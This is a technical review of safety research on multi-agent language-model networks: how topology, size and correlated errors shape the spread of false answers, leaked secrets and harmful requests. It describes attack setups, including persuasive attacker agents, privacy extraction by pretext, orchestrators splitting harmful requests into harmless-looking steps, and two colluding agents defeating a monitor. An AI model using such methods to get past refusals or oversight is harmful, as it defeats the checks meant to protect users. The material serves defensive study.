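# Extrapolating safety findings from small fixed agent networks to large changing ones

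## Small fixed networks, large changing ones, and what is measured in them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while they work. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions, some memory and often tools such as a web browser. Several agents may run on the same model. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. A single agent that plans, criticises and revises its own answer does not qualify, however many model calls it makes.

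Safety researchers test agent networks for failures that no test of a single agent would reveal. A false claim can pass from agent to agent until most of them repeat it. A hostile instruction on a web page can pass through honest agents to one that has permission to send email. Nearly all such tests use a handful of agents, with links that the experimenter sets in advance. The resulting measurements may not hold for networks of hundreds of agents that come and go and choose which others to communicate with.

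Large agent networks now exist. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 agents on one programming task without a central coordinator. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* page describes a feature that starts a group of named agents with a shared message board. CBS News (2026) reported in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* that roughly 1,200 agents had acted together in an attack on an AI company that summer.

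### Agents, rounds and links

Many experiments run in rounds. In the version that Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, use, every agent starts a round by receiving what its neighbours sent in the round before. It then reasons, calls its tools and sends messages of its own, which arrive one round later. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, writes nearly the same thing as a formula:

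yᵢ(t) = fᵢ(x, Cᵢ(t)), where Cᵢ(t) collects yⱼ(t − 1) from every neighbour j of agent i

The question is x, the answer of agent i in round t is yᵢ(t), and Cᵢ(t) is the text that agent reads. Content therefore crosses at most one link per round. Some systems have no rounds. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building multi-agent security tests, uses a scheduler that picks one agent at a time for one tool call, and the agents of Zhan and colleagues each work at their own pace. Anyone measuring speed in these systems has to count turns or minutes instead.

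The topology is the pattern of links that determines which agents can send messages to which others. With six agents numbered 1 to 6, a chain links 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on to 6. A cycle, or ring, adds a link from 6 back to 1. A star links agent 1 to each of the other five, which have no links among themselves. A tree might have 1 at the top, linked to 2 and 3, with 2 linked to 4 and 5, and 3 linked to 6. A complete graph links every agent to every other.

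An agent's degree is the number of its links. A hub is an agent with a much higher degree than the others, such as agent 1 in the star, which has degree five while the others have degree one. The path length between two agents is the number of links on the shortest route between them, and a network's diameter is its longest path length. The path length from agent 1 to agent 6 is five in the chain but one in the cycle, where the farthest agent from agent 1 is agent 4, three links away.

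These figures change very differently as a network grows. The message counts below assume that each agent sends one message along each of its links every round. They also assume that the tree fills level by level, with two agents below each agent.

| Topology | Highest degree, 6 → 600 agents | Diameter, 6 → 600 agents | Messages per round, 6 → 600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 → 2 | 5 → 599 | 10 → 1,198 |
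| Cycle | 2 → 2 | 3 → 300 | 12 → 1,200 |
| Tree | 3 → 3 | 4 → 17 | 10 → 1,198 |
| Star | 5 → 599 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 1,198 |
| Complete graph | 5 → 599 | 1 → 1 | 30 → 359,400 |

Testing a star network of six agents is quite different from testing one of 600, because the hub of the larger network has to tell 599 correspondents apart instead of five.

Debate is more a procedure than a shape, though it often appears in the same list. Agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and then a vote or a judge model decides the outcome. In the common version, every agent reads every other agent's answers, so the graph is complete.

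An experiment by Kostromin and colleagues shows how much a network's shape alone can matter. They gave each of 25 agents a coded message and placed the key with another agent as far away as the graph allowed. Solving the task takes at least 624 model calls on a chain, 600 on a ring and 96 on a star. With a rigid message format, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 100% of the time on the star, 75% on the ring and 55% on the chain. When the same model could write its messages in free text, its success rate rose to 93% on the ring and 96% on the chain. A failure rate measured on one topology therefore also depends on the message format used.

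### Failure rate, propagation speed, defence effectiveness

A failure rate is the probability of a defined bad outcome per agent, per message or per run. Published figures often leave the unit unclear. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that compute their own "attack success rate". The term refers to different events in different papers, so a rate of 60% in one benchmark may not be comparable to 60% in another.

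The metrics of Hagag and colleagues show what is at stake. A judge model gives each agent i a score Cᵢ: 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without taking them, 1 if it carried them out. From these scores they compute two numbers for a run with n agents:

spread = (C₁ + … + Cₙ) / n

attack success = 1 if at least one Cᵢ equals 1, otherwise 0

Suppose one agent out of six carries out the attack and the others refuse. Attack success is 1 and spread is 0.17. If only one agent out of 600 carries it out, attack success is still 1, but spread falls to 0.0017. Attack success alone therefore can't distinguish the two runs. Judged only by spread, the larger system would seem a hundred times safer, even though the harmful action took place in both.

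Propagation speed is the number of rounds that wrong or malicious content needs to reach a stated share of the agents. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose measuring the time until an error has reached half of them. If every agent repeats what it reads and the error starts at one end of a chain, half of six agents have it after two rounds and half of 600 after 299. In a complete graph it takes one round at either size. This time can vary very little among six agents, which may be why small studies tend to report something else. Jamshidi, for instance, divides the total hallucination rate in the last round by that in the first. Under attack and without a defence, this ratio was 1.18 on a ring, 1.37 on a complete graph and 1.45 on a scale-free graph. In a scale-free graph a few agents have very many links and most have few, a pattern that can appear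 only weakly among six agents.

Defence effectiveness is the drop in the failure rate that a safeguard produces. It should be reported alongside any loss in normal tasks completed, which Hagag and colleagues also measure. In their coding tests, a monitor that checked each action cut the attack success rate of one compromised agent from 72% to 12%. Against two colluding agents, attacks succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor. Another safeguard, which passes tool outputs through a second, isolated model, reduced normal task completion by 9.2 percentage points whether or not anyone attacked. These results come from small teams organised around a single hub, and even there a defence that works against one threat can fail against another.

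### More agents, changing members, links made during the run

In a fixed network, the experimenter sets the agents and links before the run and doesn't change them. Real deployments can have more agents, and those agents can join, leave, and form links as they work.

Researchers who add agents to a test network have to choose whether to hold the number of attackers or their share constant. One compromised agent is 17% of a network of six but only 0.17% of a network of 600, where a 17% share would take 100 attackers. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of a safeguard against poisoned memories, keeps the share fixed in its tests with 30 and 50 agents and notes that the numbers of attackers and interactions then grow with the network. Bisconti and colleagues expect the kind of failure to change as well. In their conceptual scheme, groups of two to five agents suffer from drifting meanings and copied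 instructions, while among dozens or hundreds of agents the pattern of interaction degrades the result even when each agent looks correct on its own. They have not yet tested this scheme.

When membership changes, as it does on live platforms with a hundred or more agents, the experimenter no longer sets the share of attackers. An attacker who can register new agents, or get existing ones to spawn copies, raises that share during the run. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "safe up to 20% malicious agents" is incomplete until someone specifies who may enter and who counts as a participant.

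The clearest example of agents making their own links is in the work of Zhan and colleagues. All their agents started from the same prompt, apart from an ID. With 128 agents, they picked reviewers who had relevant experience and went back to the same ones later. With 1,024, an agent that wanted its code merged would write to several candidates, take the first valid reply and cancel the other requests. Nobody set these links beforehand, so an agent's degree is a result of the run, and a popular code-merger can become a hub that appears in no diagram of the system. The agents also had a shared log whose new entries went to every other agent. The system therefore had two topologies, a sparse one of direct messages and a denser one through which a false finding in the log would have spread.

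### How many agents published tests use

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Membership is fixed in 42 of them, including NetSafe, a 2025 study of topology and safety. The other two allow some spawning of new agents under a single administrator. Thirty-eight of the 44 report the topology, but only 18 give an exact number of agents. Readers of the other 26 do not know the exact network size they would be extrapolating from.

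Individual studies illustrate the range. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built teams for five professional fields, such as law and finance, and attacked them in six ways. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses this benchmark, among others, to evaluate a new defence. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, followed attacks from a low-privilege agent to one that can execute actions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) concerns groups that govern a common resource, and *Emergence World* (2026) concerns simulated societies that run for days. *WebWeaver* (2026) describes an attack that infers a system's topology from the inside.

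| Study | Agents | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 4 | 300 attack cases, 100 harmless tasks |
| Safin and colleagues | 4 | one pipeline of set roles |
| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | 5 | five random seeds per main condition |
| Jamshidi | 6 | 5 rounds, 100 runs per configuration |
| *Emergence World* | 10 | 15 days, one reported run per condition |
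| *WebWeaver* | 5 to 20 | four question sets |
| Kostromin and colleagues | 3 to 25 | three runs per configuration |
| *MAPLE-Guard* | up to 50 | 3 rounds |

### Why tests stay small

Tests use small networks partly because these used to match practice, and otherwise mostly because of cost. *WebWeaver*, from March 2026, puts typical deployments at two to ten agents and therefore treats 20 as more than enough.

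In a complete graph of N agents, each agent writes to the N − 1 others, so a round carries N(N − 1) directed messages. Six agents send 30 messages and 600 send 359,400, so 100 times as many agents send almost 12,000 times as many messages. Model calls grow more slowly, from six a round to 600, because an agent can write one answer and send everyone a copy. The amount of reading, however, becomes unmanageable. Jamshidi capped answers at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent with five neighbours reads at most 2,560 tokens a round. With 599 neighbours it would read up to 306,688, and all 600 agents together would read up to about 184 million. Jamshidi used 100 repeats with six agents. With 600 agents, 100 repeats of a single round on a single question would the bring the total to about 18 billion tokens.

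The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is also a limit. A window of 200,000 tokens cannot hold one such round, and a window of a million holds three. An experimenter can shorten the messages, summarise them or deliver only a sample, but each of these changes what the agents see, so the large run then differs from the small one in more than the number of agents.

Sparse graphs help only when agents mostly need their neighbours. In the coded-message task, the minimum number of calls on a chain grows with the square of the number of agents, so 25 agents need 624 calls and 600 would need 360,000. A star of 600 agents would need 2,396 calls, and the hub would make half of them.

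Each added condition multiplies the cost of an experiment. Hagag and colleagues ran about 90 combinations of attack, defence, topology and model, only a fraction of what their framework allows, and cite cost as the reason. *Emergence World*, which has ten agents and more than 120 tools, uses the cheaper "mini" and "flash" versions of each company's models and warns that the flagship versions might behave differently.

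Reproducibility also favours small networks, because language models give varying answers and spending more of the budget on agents leaves less for repeated runs. Across repeated runs of *Emergence World*, the broad behaviour of each society was consistent but the specific numbers varied. Kostromin and colleagues ran each configuration three times, and one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 27% success on a 25-agent star network with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Three runs with that much scatter cannot show whether going from 20 agents to 25 made a difference.

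## Listing what a small study held fixed

Extrapolation starts with a list of everything the small study kept constant, because any item on it may differ in the larger network. For example, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing how a network's shape affects its safety, used a handful of agents, one attacker, a few standard graphs and a fixed number of rounds. Later work has followed this pattern. The conference version (2025) adds tests with other models and other attacker positions.

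### Six agents, one attacker, five graphs

Each network had six agents running the same model, GPT-4o-mini. In the first of ten rounds, every agent worked on a question alone and wrote down its answer, its reasoning and a short memory. In each later round, it read its neighbours' answers and reasoning, looked back at its own, and answered again. The attacker had instructions to defend an assigned wrong answer as its own opinion and to explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken. The honest agents had instructions to change their answer if they found another agent's reasoning valid.

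The questions were 153 factual statements to judge true or false, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 mathematical word problems. The prompt that generated the factual statements asked only for correct ones, so the attacker apparently always argued for "false". The outcome was the honest agents' average accuracy, so subtracting it from 100% gives a failure rate per agent. The table gives final accuracies in per cent. In the last column, a second attacker replaces one honest agent.

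| Topology | Attacker's place | Average links from attacker to the others | Factual | Commonsense | Maths | Factual, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | end | 3.0 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Cycle | any (all alike) | 1.8 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 | 71.7 |
| Tree | root | 1.6 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 | 63.4 |
| Star | centre | 1.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 | 57.0 |
| Complete graph | any (all alike) | 1.0 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 | 58.5 |

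Without an attacker, factual accuracy ended between 91.8% and 93.7% in all five graphs, so nearly all of the spread in the factual column comes from the attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that more highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The star fits this, but the complete graph, which has the most links, came second on factual questions and first on maths with one attacker. Testing only one attacker would have made the complete graph look fairly safe. With two, its factual accuracy dropped by 22 points and finished below that of the cycle and the tree.

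The maths ranking is weak evidence in any case. The best and worst graphs are only 2.8 points apart, and even without an attacker, the complete graph scored higher than the chain (89.4% to 87.6%). The attack lowered the complete graph's accuracy by 3.5 points and the chain's by 3.9. Yu and colleagues report variances of around 10⁻³ across three runs. If they calculated these from accuracies on a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation is about 3 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst graphs.

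The study also treats the last round as a steady state. On factual questions, however, the chain and the cycle each lost 0.9 points in that round, and the star lost 0.4. The sparse graphs were still getting worse, so part of their advantage may be that the false answer takes longer to spread through them.

Other kinds of content hardly spread. When the attacker defended stereotypes, the honest GPT-4o-mini agents almost always rejected them, whatever the graph. A test with harmful instructions used GPT-3.5-Turbo and put one honest agent in a complete graph with five attackers. The honest agent's toxicity score stayed at 0.10, while the attackers averaged 0.92. A topology ranking obtained with false facts therefore may not apply to harmful instructions, which may spread too little for the topologies to be ranked.

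### The attacker's position

In the main runs, the attacker was at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star. It was therefore in the most remote position available in the safest graph, the chain, and in the most central position in the least safe, the star.

The star also seems to be something other than a plain star. Yu and colleagues give each graph's efficiency, which is the average of 1/d over all pairs of agents, where d is the path length between them. In a plain star of six, five pairs are one link apart and ten are two links apart:

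(5 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 15 = 0.667

The published figure, 0.833, is the value for a hub whose five neighbours also form a ring, where ten pairs are one link apart and five are two apart. The attacker's published centrality, 0.544, fits the same graph. Later studies call this shape a star-ring and test it separately from the star, so "the star is least safe" may refer to different networks in different papers.

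Yu and colleagues contradict themselves about how distance affects safety. In the abstract, they write that networks with greater average distances from the attacker are safer, but in a discussion heading they write that a *smaller* average distance is safer. The evidence under that heading supports the abstract. One agent's accuracy is about 10 points lower in the cycle, where it is next to the attacker, than in the chain, where it is five links away. The heading is probably a mistake, and the conference version omits the point.

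Even the sensible version explains only part of the results. Average distance puts the chain, cycle, tree and star-ring in the right order on factual questions. But the star-ring and the complete graph have the same average distance, 1.0, and their accuracies differ by 13.6 points. One possible reason is the attacker's share of what each honest agent reads. In the complete graph, an honest agent reads one attacker and four honest agents, so the share is one in five, and factual accuracy was 80.4%. In the star-ring, it reads the attacker and two neighbours, so the share is one in three, and accuracy was 66.8%. With two attackers in the complete graph, the share is two in five, and accuracy was 58.5%. Accuracy on the other two question sets falls in the same order. Three cases can't establish a rule, but this one would matter a great deal for extrapolation, because as the network grows around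 a single attacker, the share shrinks towards zero in a complete graph but stays at one in three in a star-ring.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict safety from the graph alone. Their best measure was the share of shortest paths that pass through the attacker. Its rank correlation with the measured safety ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged only 0.37 over the three question sets. They conclude that only experiments can establish how safe a topology is.

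However, their comparison of the two measures uses inconsistent signs. They count "more exposed, less accurate" as a positive correlation for the path measure but as a negative one for the attacker's centrality, where they report −0.90 on both factual and commonsense questions. With the same sign convention, centrality averages 0.57 and is the better predictor. Recalculating the path measure's commonsense figure gives 0.50 instead of the printed 0.10, which raises its average to 0.50, still below centrality's. The more central the attacker was, the worse the honest agents did, at least on two of the three question sets.

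However, a direct test in the conference version suggests that the topology matters more than the attacker's position. When Yu and colleagues moved the star's attacker from the centre to the edge, accuracy on commonsense questions rose by only 1.9 points, to 55.5%, and the star remained the least accurate of the five graphs. Moving the chain's attacker one place inwards, closer to the other agents, also raised accuracy, by 2.2 points, so changes of this size may well be noise. With only five graphs, almost any measure that puts the chain at one end and the star at the other will correlate well with the results.

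### The size test

NetSafe also includes a small test of network size, using factual questions and increasing the number of honest agents alongside a single attacker. In the star network, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.1% as honest agents rose from seven to nine. Yu and colleagues conclude that adding honest agents does little for safety and can even reduce it.

The starting point of this series is unclear. The introduction gives the star's scores as 75.0%, 74.9% and 71.1%, but in the main experiment 75.0% is the tree's score and the star's is 66.8%. The later text calls 74.9% the star's peak, which makes sense only if the series starts at 66.8%. If it starts at 75.0%, the star's score fell by 3.9 points between five honest agents and nine; if it starts at 66.8%, the score rose by 4.3. The tree's series has the same problem, since it starts at 78.2%, the cycle's score.

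Even a clean series would be difficult to interpret. Between the last two points, the attacker's share of the network fell from one in eight to one in ten, which should help the honest agents if share matters. The drop of 3.8 points is also close to the possible standard deviation between runs, and ten agents is still far fewer than hundreds. A separate test of a nine-agent grid ended at 85.6%, above every six-agent graph in the main experiment, but the grid differed from those graphs in both size and shape.

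### Factors that small designs mix together

Most of these difficulties come from factors that change together in a network of six agents. The table lists the main pairs of factors, each with a comparison that would separate their effects.

| Mixed together | What happens with six agents | A comparison that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Number and share of attackers | A second attacker doubles both and removes an honest agent | 1 attacker in 60 agents against 10 in 60, each compared with 1 in 6 |
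| Link density and path length | The graphs with the most links also have the shortest paths | A chain and a plain star, which have equally many links at any size |
| Hub position and topology | The attacker holds the hub in the main star runs | Attacker at the hub and at the edge, at every size |
| Topology and model | One model produces the main ranking | The same graphs with several models |
| Resistance and delay | Ten rounds are enough to cross any of the graphs | Rounds that increase with the network's diameter |

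Density and path length need particular care because a large network can have few links without having long paths. At 600 agents, a chain and a plain star both have very few links, but only the chain has long paths. "Low connectivity is safer" could mean that few links are safer or that long paths are. The choice of reading makes little difference to the advice at six agents, but at 600 both graphs count as safer under the first reading and only the chain does under the second. How quickly content crosses such a graph, and whether it keeps spreading, depends on further quantities that need a separate model.

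The choice of model can affect results more than topology does. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3 Haiku, final factual accuracy was 28.6% in the chain, 20.0% in the tree, 18.9% in the complete graph, 15.1% in the cycle and 9.4% in the star. The chain still ranked first and the star last, but the order of the three graphs between them changed. Haiku's accuracy in its best graph was 38 points below GPT-4o-mini's in its worst. Random guessing on true-or-false questions would score 50%, so the attacker must have persuaded most of the Haiku agents.

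The near-immunity to stereotypes also depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on the same stereotype questions fell from about 96% to about 70% in both the chain and the complete graph. Yu and colleagues describe the other models as behaving similarly, which is fair for the direction of the change but not for its size.

### Rankings across tasks and models

If a topology ranking changes while the network stays small, there is little reason to trust it in a large one. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the ORBIT researchers, tested this with a different threat. The agents are all honest, but a malicious user asks for something harmful, and the study tests whether the system carries it out.

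The researchers adapted three single-agent benchmarks for browser control, desktop use and writing code. They tested 13 configurations, which varied in how the agents divided the work, which agents could communicate, and what each could see of the others' history. They recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused during execution, took some harmful action, or completed the harmful task. They also measured success on legitimate tasks.

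With GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. A star network with an orchestrator and two specialists completed 38%, and one with four specialists completed 31%. The orchestrator breaks the request into small steps, such as opening a page or filling in a field, and none of these looks harmful to the specialist that receives it. With four specialists, refusals at the planning stage dropped from 75% to 45%. But a star in which the orchestrator delegated one action at a time to a general-purpose agent completed only 3%. The same topology could be safer or more dangerous than a single agent, depending on how the work was divided.

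The topologies also changed places between tasks. With the work divided among specialists, the share of harmful tasks completed was:

| Task | Star | Chain | Mesh (no central coordinator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser control | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |

Of the three topologies, the star was the most dangerous on browser tasks and the least dangerous on coding tasks. With 100 harmful browser tasks and 160 coding tasks, the gaps between star and chain are too large to be sampling noise. Hagag and colleagues suspect that the risk depends on how much of the original request each agent sees. In the coding chain, for instance, each agent works from the previous agent's output, so the harmful purpose may no longer be visible by the end. They have not separated this effect from other differences between the tasks. Sharing the agents' full history made only one of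 six combinations of topology and task safer.

All six models ran the browser tasks, but only three ran the desktop tasks and two ran the coding tasks. The desktop results rest on 44 harmful requests, so the 4.5% that a single agent completed is two requests. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks in any configuration and none of the coding tasks, so its results give almost no basis for ranking the configurations. Architecture made a large difference mainly for models that refused less consistently. Qwen3-VL's completion rate, for example, rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists.

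### Leaked secrets and distance

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document containing invented personal details. Over ten rounds, an attacking agent tried to obtain them by presenting its questions as necessary for the shared task. The researchers tested six topologies with four, five and six agents and four models, and measured the share of 104 details that the attacker recovered.

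With six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, 25.3% of the details leaked in the complete graph, 23.2% in the star, 15.1% in the tree and 13.0% in the chain. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the same order at lower rates. With GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked most, at 5.3%, followed by the complete graph at 4.3% and the chain at 4.1%. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that topology rankings hold across models, but concede in their conclusion that rankings vary more for models that leak little. The GPT-4o-mini figures have standard deviations of up to 3 points, which is too much variation to confirm or refute the ranking.

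Liu and colleagues also moved the attacker and the target around within each graph, and these results are more useful. Sorted by the number of links between attacker and target, their selected placements for six Llama agents give the following leakage rates:

| Links between attacker and target | Chain | Cycle | Tree | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–28% | 29% | 23–28% | 26–31% | 22–28% |
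| 2 | 7–16% | 15% | 13–15% | 13% | – |
| 3 | 4–6% | 6% | 6% | – | – |
| 4 | 2–4% | – | 4–5% | – | – |
| 5 | 1% | – | – | – | – |

At a given distance, topology makes little difference to leakage. A chain leaks less than a complete graph on average mainly because its agents are farther apart. Distance is therefore a better basis for extrapolation than a ranking of topologies. In a chain of 600 agents, the average pair is about 200 links apart, so the average leakage over all pairs would be tiny. But these data give no reason to expect two adjacent agents to leak less than they do in a chain of six, and the average would hide that leakage.

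Distance did not explain NetSafe's results nearly as well, which may be because false answers spread differently from secrets. An agent that reads a secret either repeats it or doesn't, whereas an agent that reads a false answer also reads correct ones from its other neighbours. If so, predicting how a leak spreads in a larger network requires the distances between agents, while for a false belief it requires knowing what else each agent reads.

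### The case for topology as the deciding factor

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interaction topology determines the safety and fairness of agent systems, and that the size and alignment of the models only strengthen or weaken its effects. Their definition of topology includes the order in which agents speak and how the system combines their outputs.

In the experiment, four agents assess loan applications as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four use the same model, and each agent's instructions stay the same throughout. The 5,760 synthetic applications cover every combination of six attributes, such as credit score, income and visa status. In the sequential version, which has 24 possible orders, each agent reads everything the earlier ones wrote and the last one decides. In the parallel version, the four work independently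 and a judge model decides.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, approval rates ranged from 67% to over 95% depending only on the order in which the agents spoke. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the range was 14 points. Another passage gives these ranges as 59 and 21 points. Because the agents were identical in every order, this is a strong argument against judging a system by testing its agents one at a time.

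The study is weaker evidence that topology matters more than the model. All 24 orders are the same chain of four and differ only in which role holds which position, much as the attacker in NetSafe could be at the end of a chain or one place in. The parallel version removes the effect of order, because the agents never read each other, but it also adds a judge. With the small model, this judge approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the larger model, it approved 75% of the low-credit applications and 90% of the high-credit ones. The topology was the same for both models, and the model's size determined whether the failure occurred.

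Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge that this failure depends on scale and that "no single topology is universally safe". They also claim that larger models make topology's effects stronger. Their figures support this for agreement between agents, which rose from roughly 90% with the small model to over 99.9% with the large ones. The share of errors that later agents corrected fell from 20% to under 0.1%. But both sets of ranges for the effect of order suggest that it was weaker with the larger models.

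Their recommendation to test a system under several topologies holds up better than the thesis behind it. But Hagag and colleagues found that the ranking of star and chain topologies reversed between two tasks with the same model, so varying topology alone is not enough, even at a fixed size. The model, the task and the position of each role or attacker must either match the larger deployment or also vary in the test.

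## Carrying failure rates over to more agents

A failure rate from a small study may not apply to a larger deployment, even when the model, the task and each agent's position match. "Failure rate" can mean the probability that a given agent fails, the probability that at least one agent fails, the expected share of agents that fail, or the probability that the system's final output is wrong. If agents rarely fail, these figures are close together in a network of five, but in a network of 500 the probability that a given agent fails can be near zero while the probability that at least one fails is near 100%.

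### When agents fail independently

If each of N agents fails with probability p, and one agent's failure makes another's no more likely, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent fails independently with probability p = 1%, the probability of at least one failure is 4.9% for five agents and 99.3% for 500. The expected share of failing agents is 1% in both networks, though the expected number rises from 0.05 to 5. Which figure matters depends on the harm. If one agent is enough to leak a password, the probability of at least one failure is the relevant figure. If 500 agents each translate a different document, the expected share is more useful.

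How often the final output is wrong depends on how the system combines the agents' work. In a chain where every step must be right and no later agent corrects an earlier one, the output is wrong whenever any agent fails, which is again 4.9% of the time with five agents and 99.3% with 500. Under a majority vote, adding agents with the same 1% failure rate makes errors rarer. Five agents get it wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, and 500 practically never do.

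Real groups can differ greatly from what these formulas predict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number. None of the agents was malicious or had a stake in the result. A run succeeded only if all the agents ended on the same value and one of them had started with it. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. If success required each agent to do its part independently, groups of 16 would have succeeded in 0.466⁴ of runs, or about 5%. The comparison is rough because the figures average over two models and two prompts, but increasing group size seems to have reduced success less than independence implies.

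Voting systems have a further weak point, the step that combines the votes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, write the failure probability of such a system as

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ

Here v is the probability that the voting step itself fails, and Φ is the probability that enough agents fail to outvote the rest. Adding agents can lower Φ but not v. The researchers tested a system in which three models read a regulator's web page and list the official hazard statements for a chemical. On chemicals with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The vote was wrong once in 70 runs, so it protected against the weakest model's errors but did not improve on the best model. The researchers estimate that a voting step that failed 5% of the time would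 remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini.

### When agents fail together

Now suppose that all 500 agents run the same model, receive the same input, and fail on the same 1% of inputs. The probability of at least one failure stays at 1%, but when one agent fails, all 500 do, so voting doesn't help. The expected share of agents that fail is still 1%. It is the only group-level figure here that correlation doesn't change, so it doesn't indicate the risk of a collective failure.

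Most networks will be somewhere between these extremes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model for this: with probability ρ all agents share one outcome, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. ρ is then also the correlation between any two agents' failures, and

P(at least one failure) = ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)^N]

Another option is the beta-binomial model, which Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, apply to repeated answers from one model. Each input has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the agents fail independently at that probability. This gives

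P(at least one failure) = 1 − ∏ (β + i)/(α + β + i), for i = 0 to N − 1

where α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The table compares the two models with the extreme cases, using p = 1% throughout.

| | Independent | Shared outcome, ρ = 0.4 | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.4 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share failing | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one failure, 5 agents | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1% |
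| At least one failure, 500 agents | 99.3% | 60.0% | 8.9% | 1% |
| Majority fails, 5 agents | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Majority fails, 500 agents | about 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% |

The two middle columns have the same failure rate per agent and the same correlation. With five agents, their chances of at least one failure differ by less than a percentage point, and it would take several thousand runs to tell them apart. With 500 agents, the chance is 60% in the shared-outcome model and 8.9% in the beta-binomial model. In the shared-outcome model, agents' failures are independent of one another on 60% of inputs, and on those inputs at least one of 500 agents almost always fails. In the beta-binomial model, most inputs are so easy that even 500 agents rarely produce a failure, while on a few inputs nearly every agent fails. A small study that reports only an average correlation therefore doesn't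 show which result to expect with 500 agents. Reporting how many agents failed on each input would help.

The choice between the two models matters much less for a majority vote, because in both, adding agents soon stops helping. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of a vote among independent samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

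### How correlated language models are

The value of 0.4 is realistic for at least one task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

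effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For k = 9 this is 2.18, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models judge the same items ten times each. On the main part of their benchmark, the correlations within each model were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Many agent networks run entirely on one model. Yang and colleagues also identify shared prompts and shared sources of evidence as causes of correlated behaviour.

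Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed, so they can't be used as ρ. They matter for voting because models that make the same mistake can outvote the correct answer, which rarely happens when errors are scattered.

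Choosing dissimilar models makes their failures somewhat less correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used text compression to measure how differently 38 models write, then compared their wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs did not fail independently.

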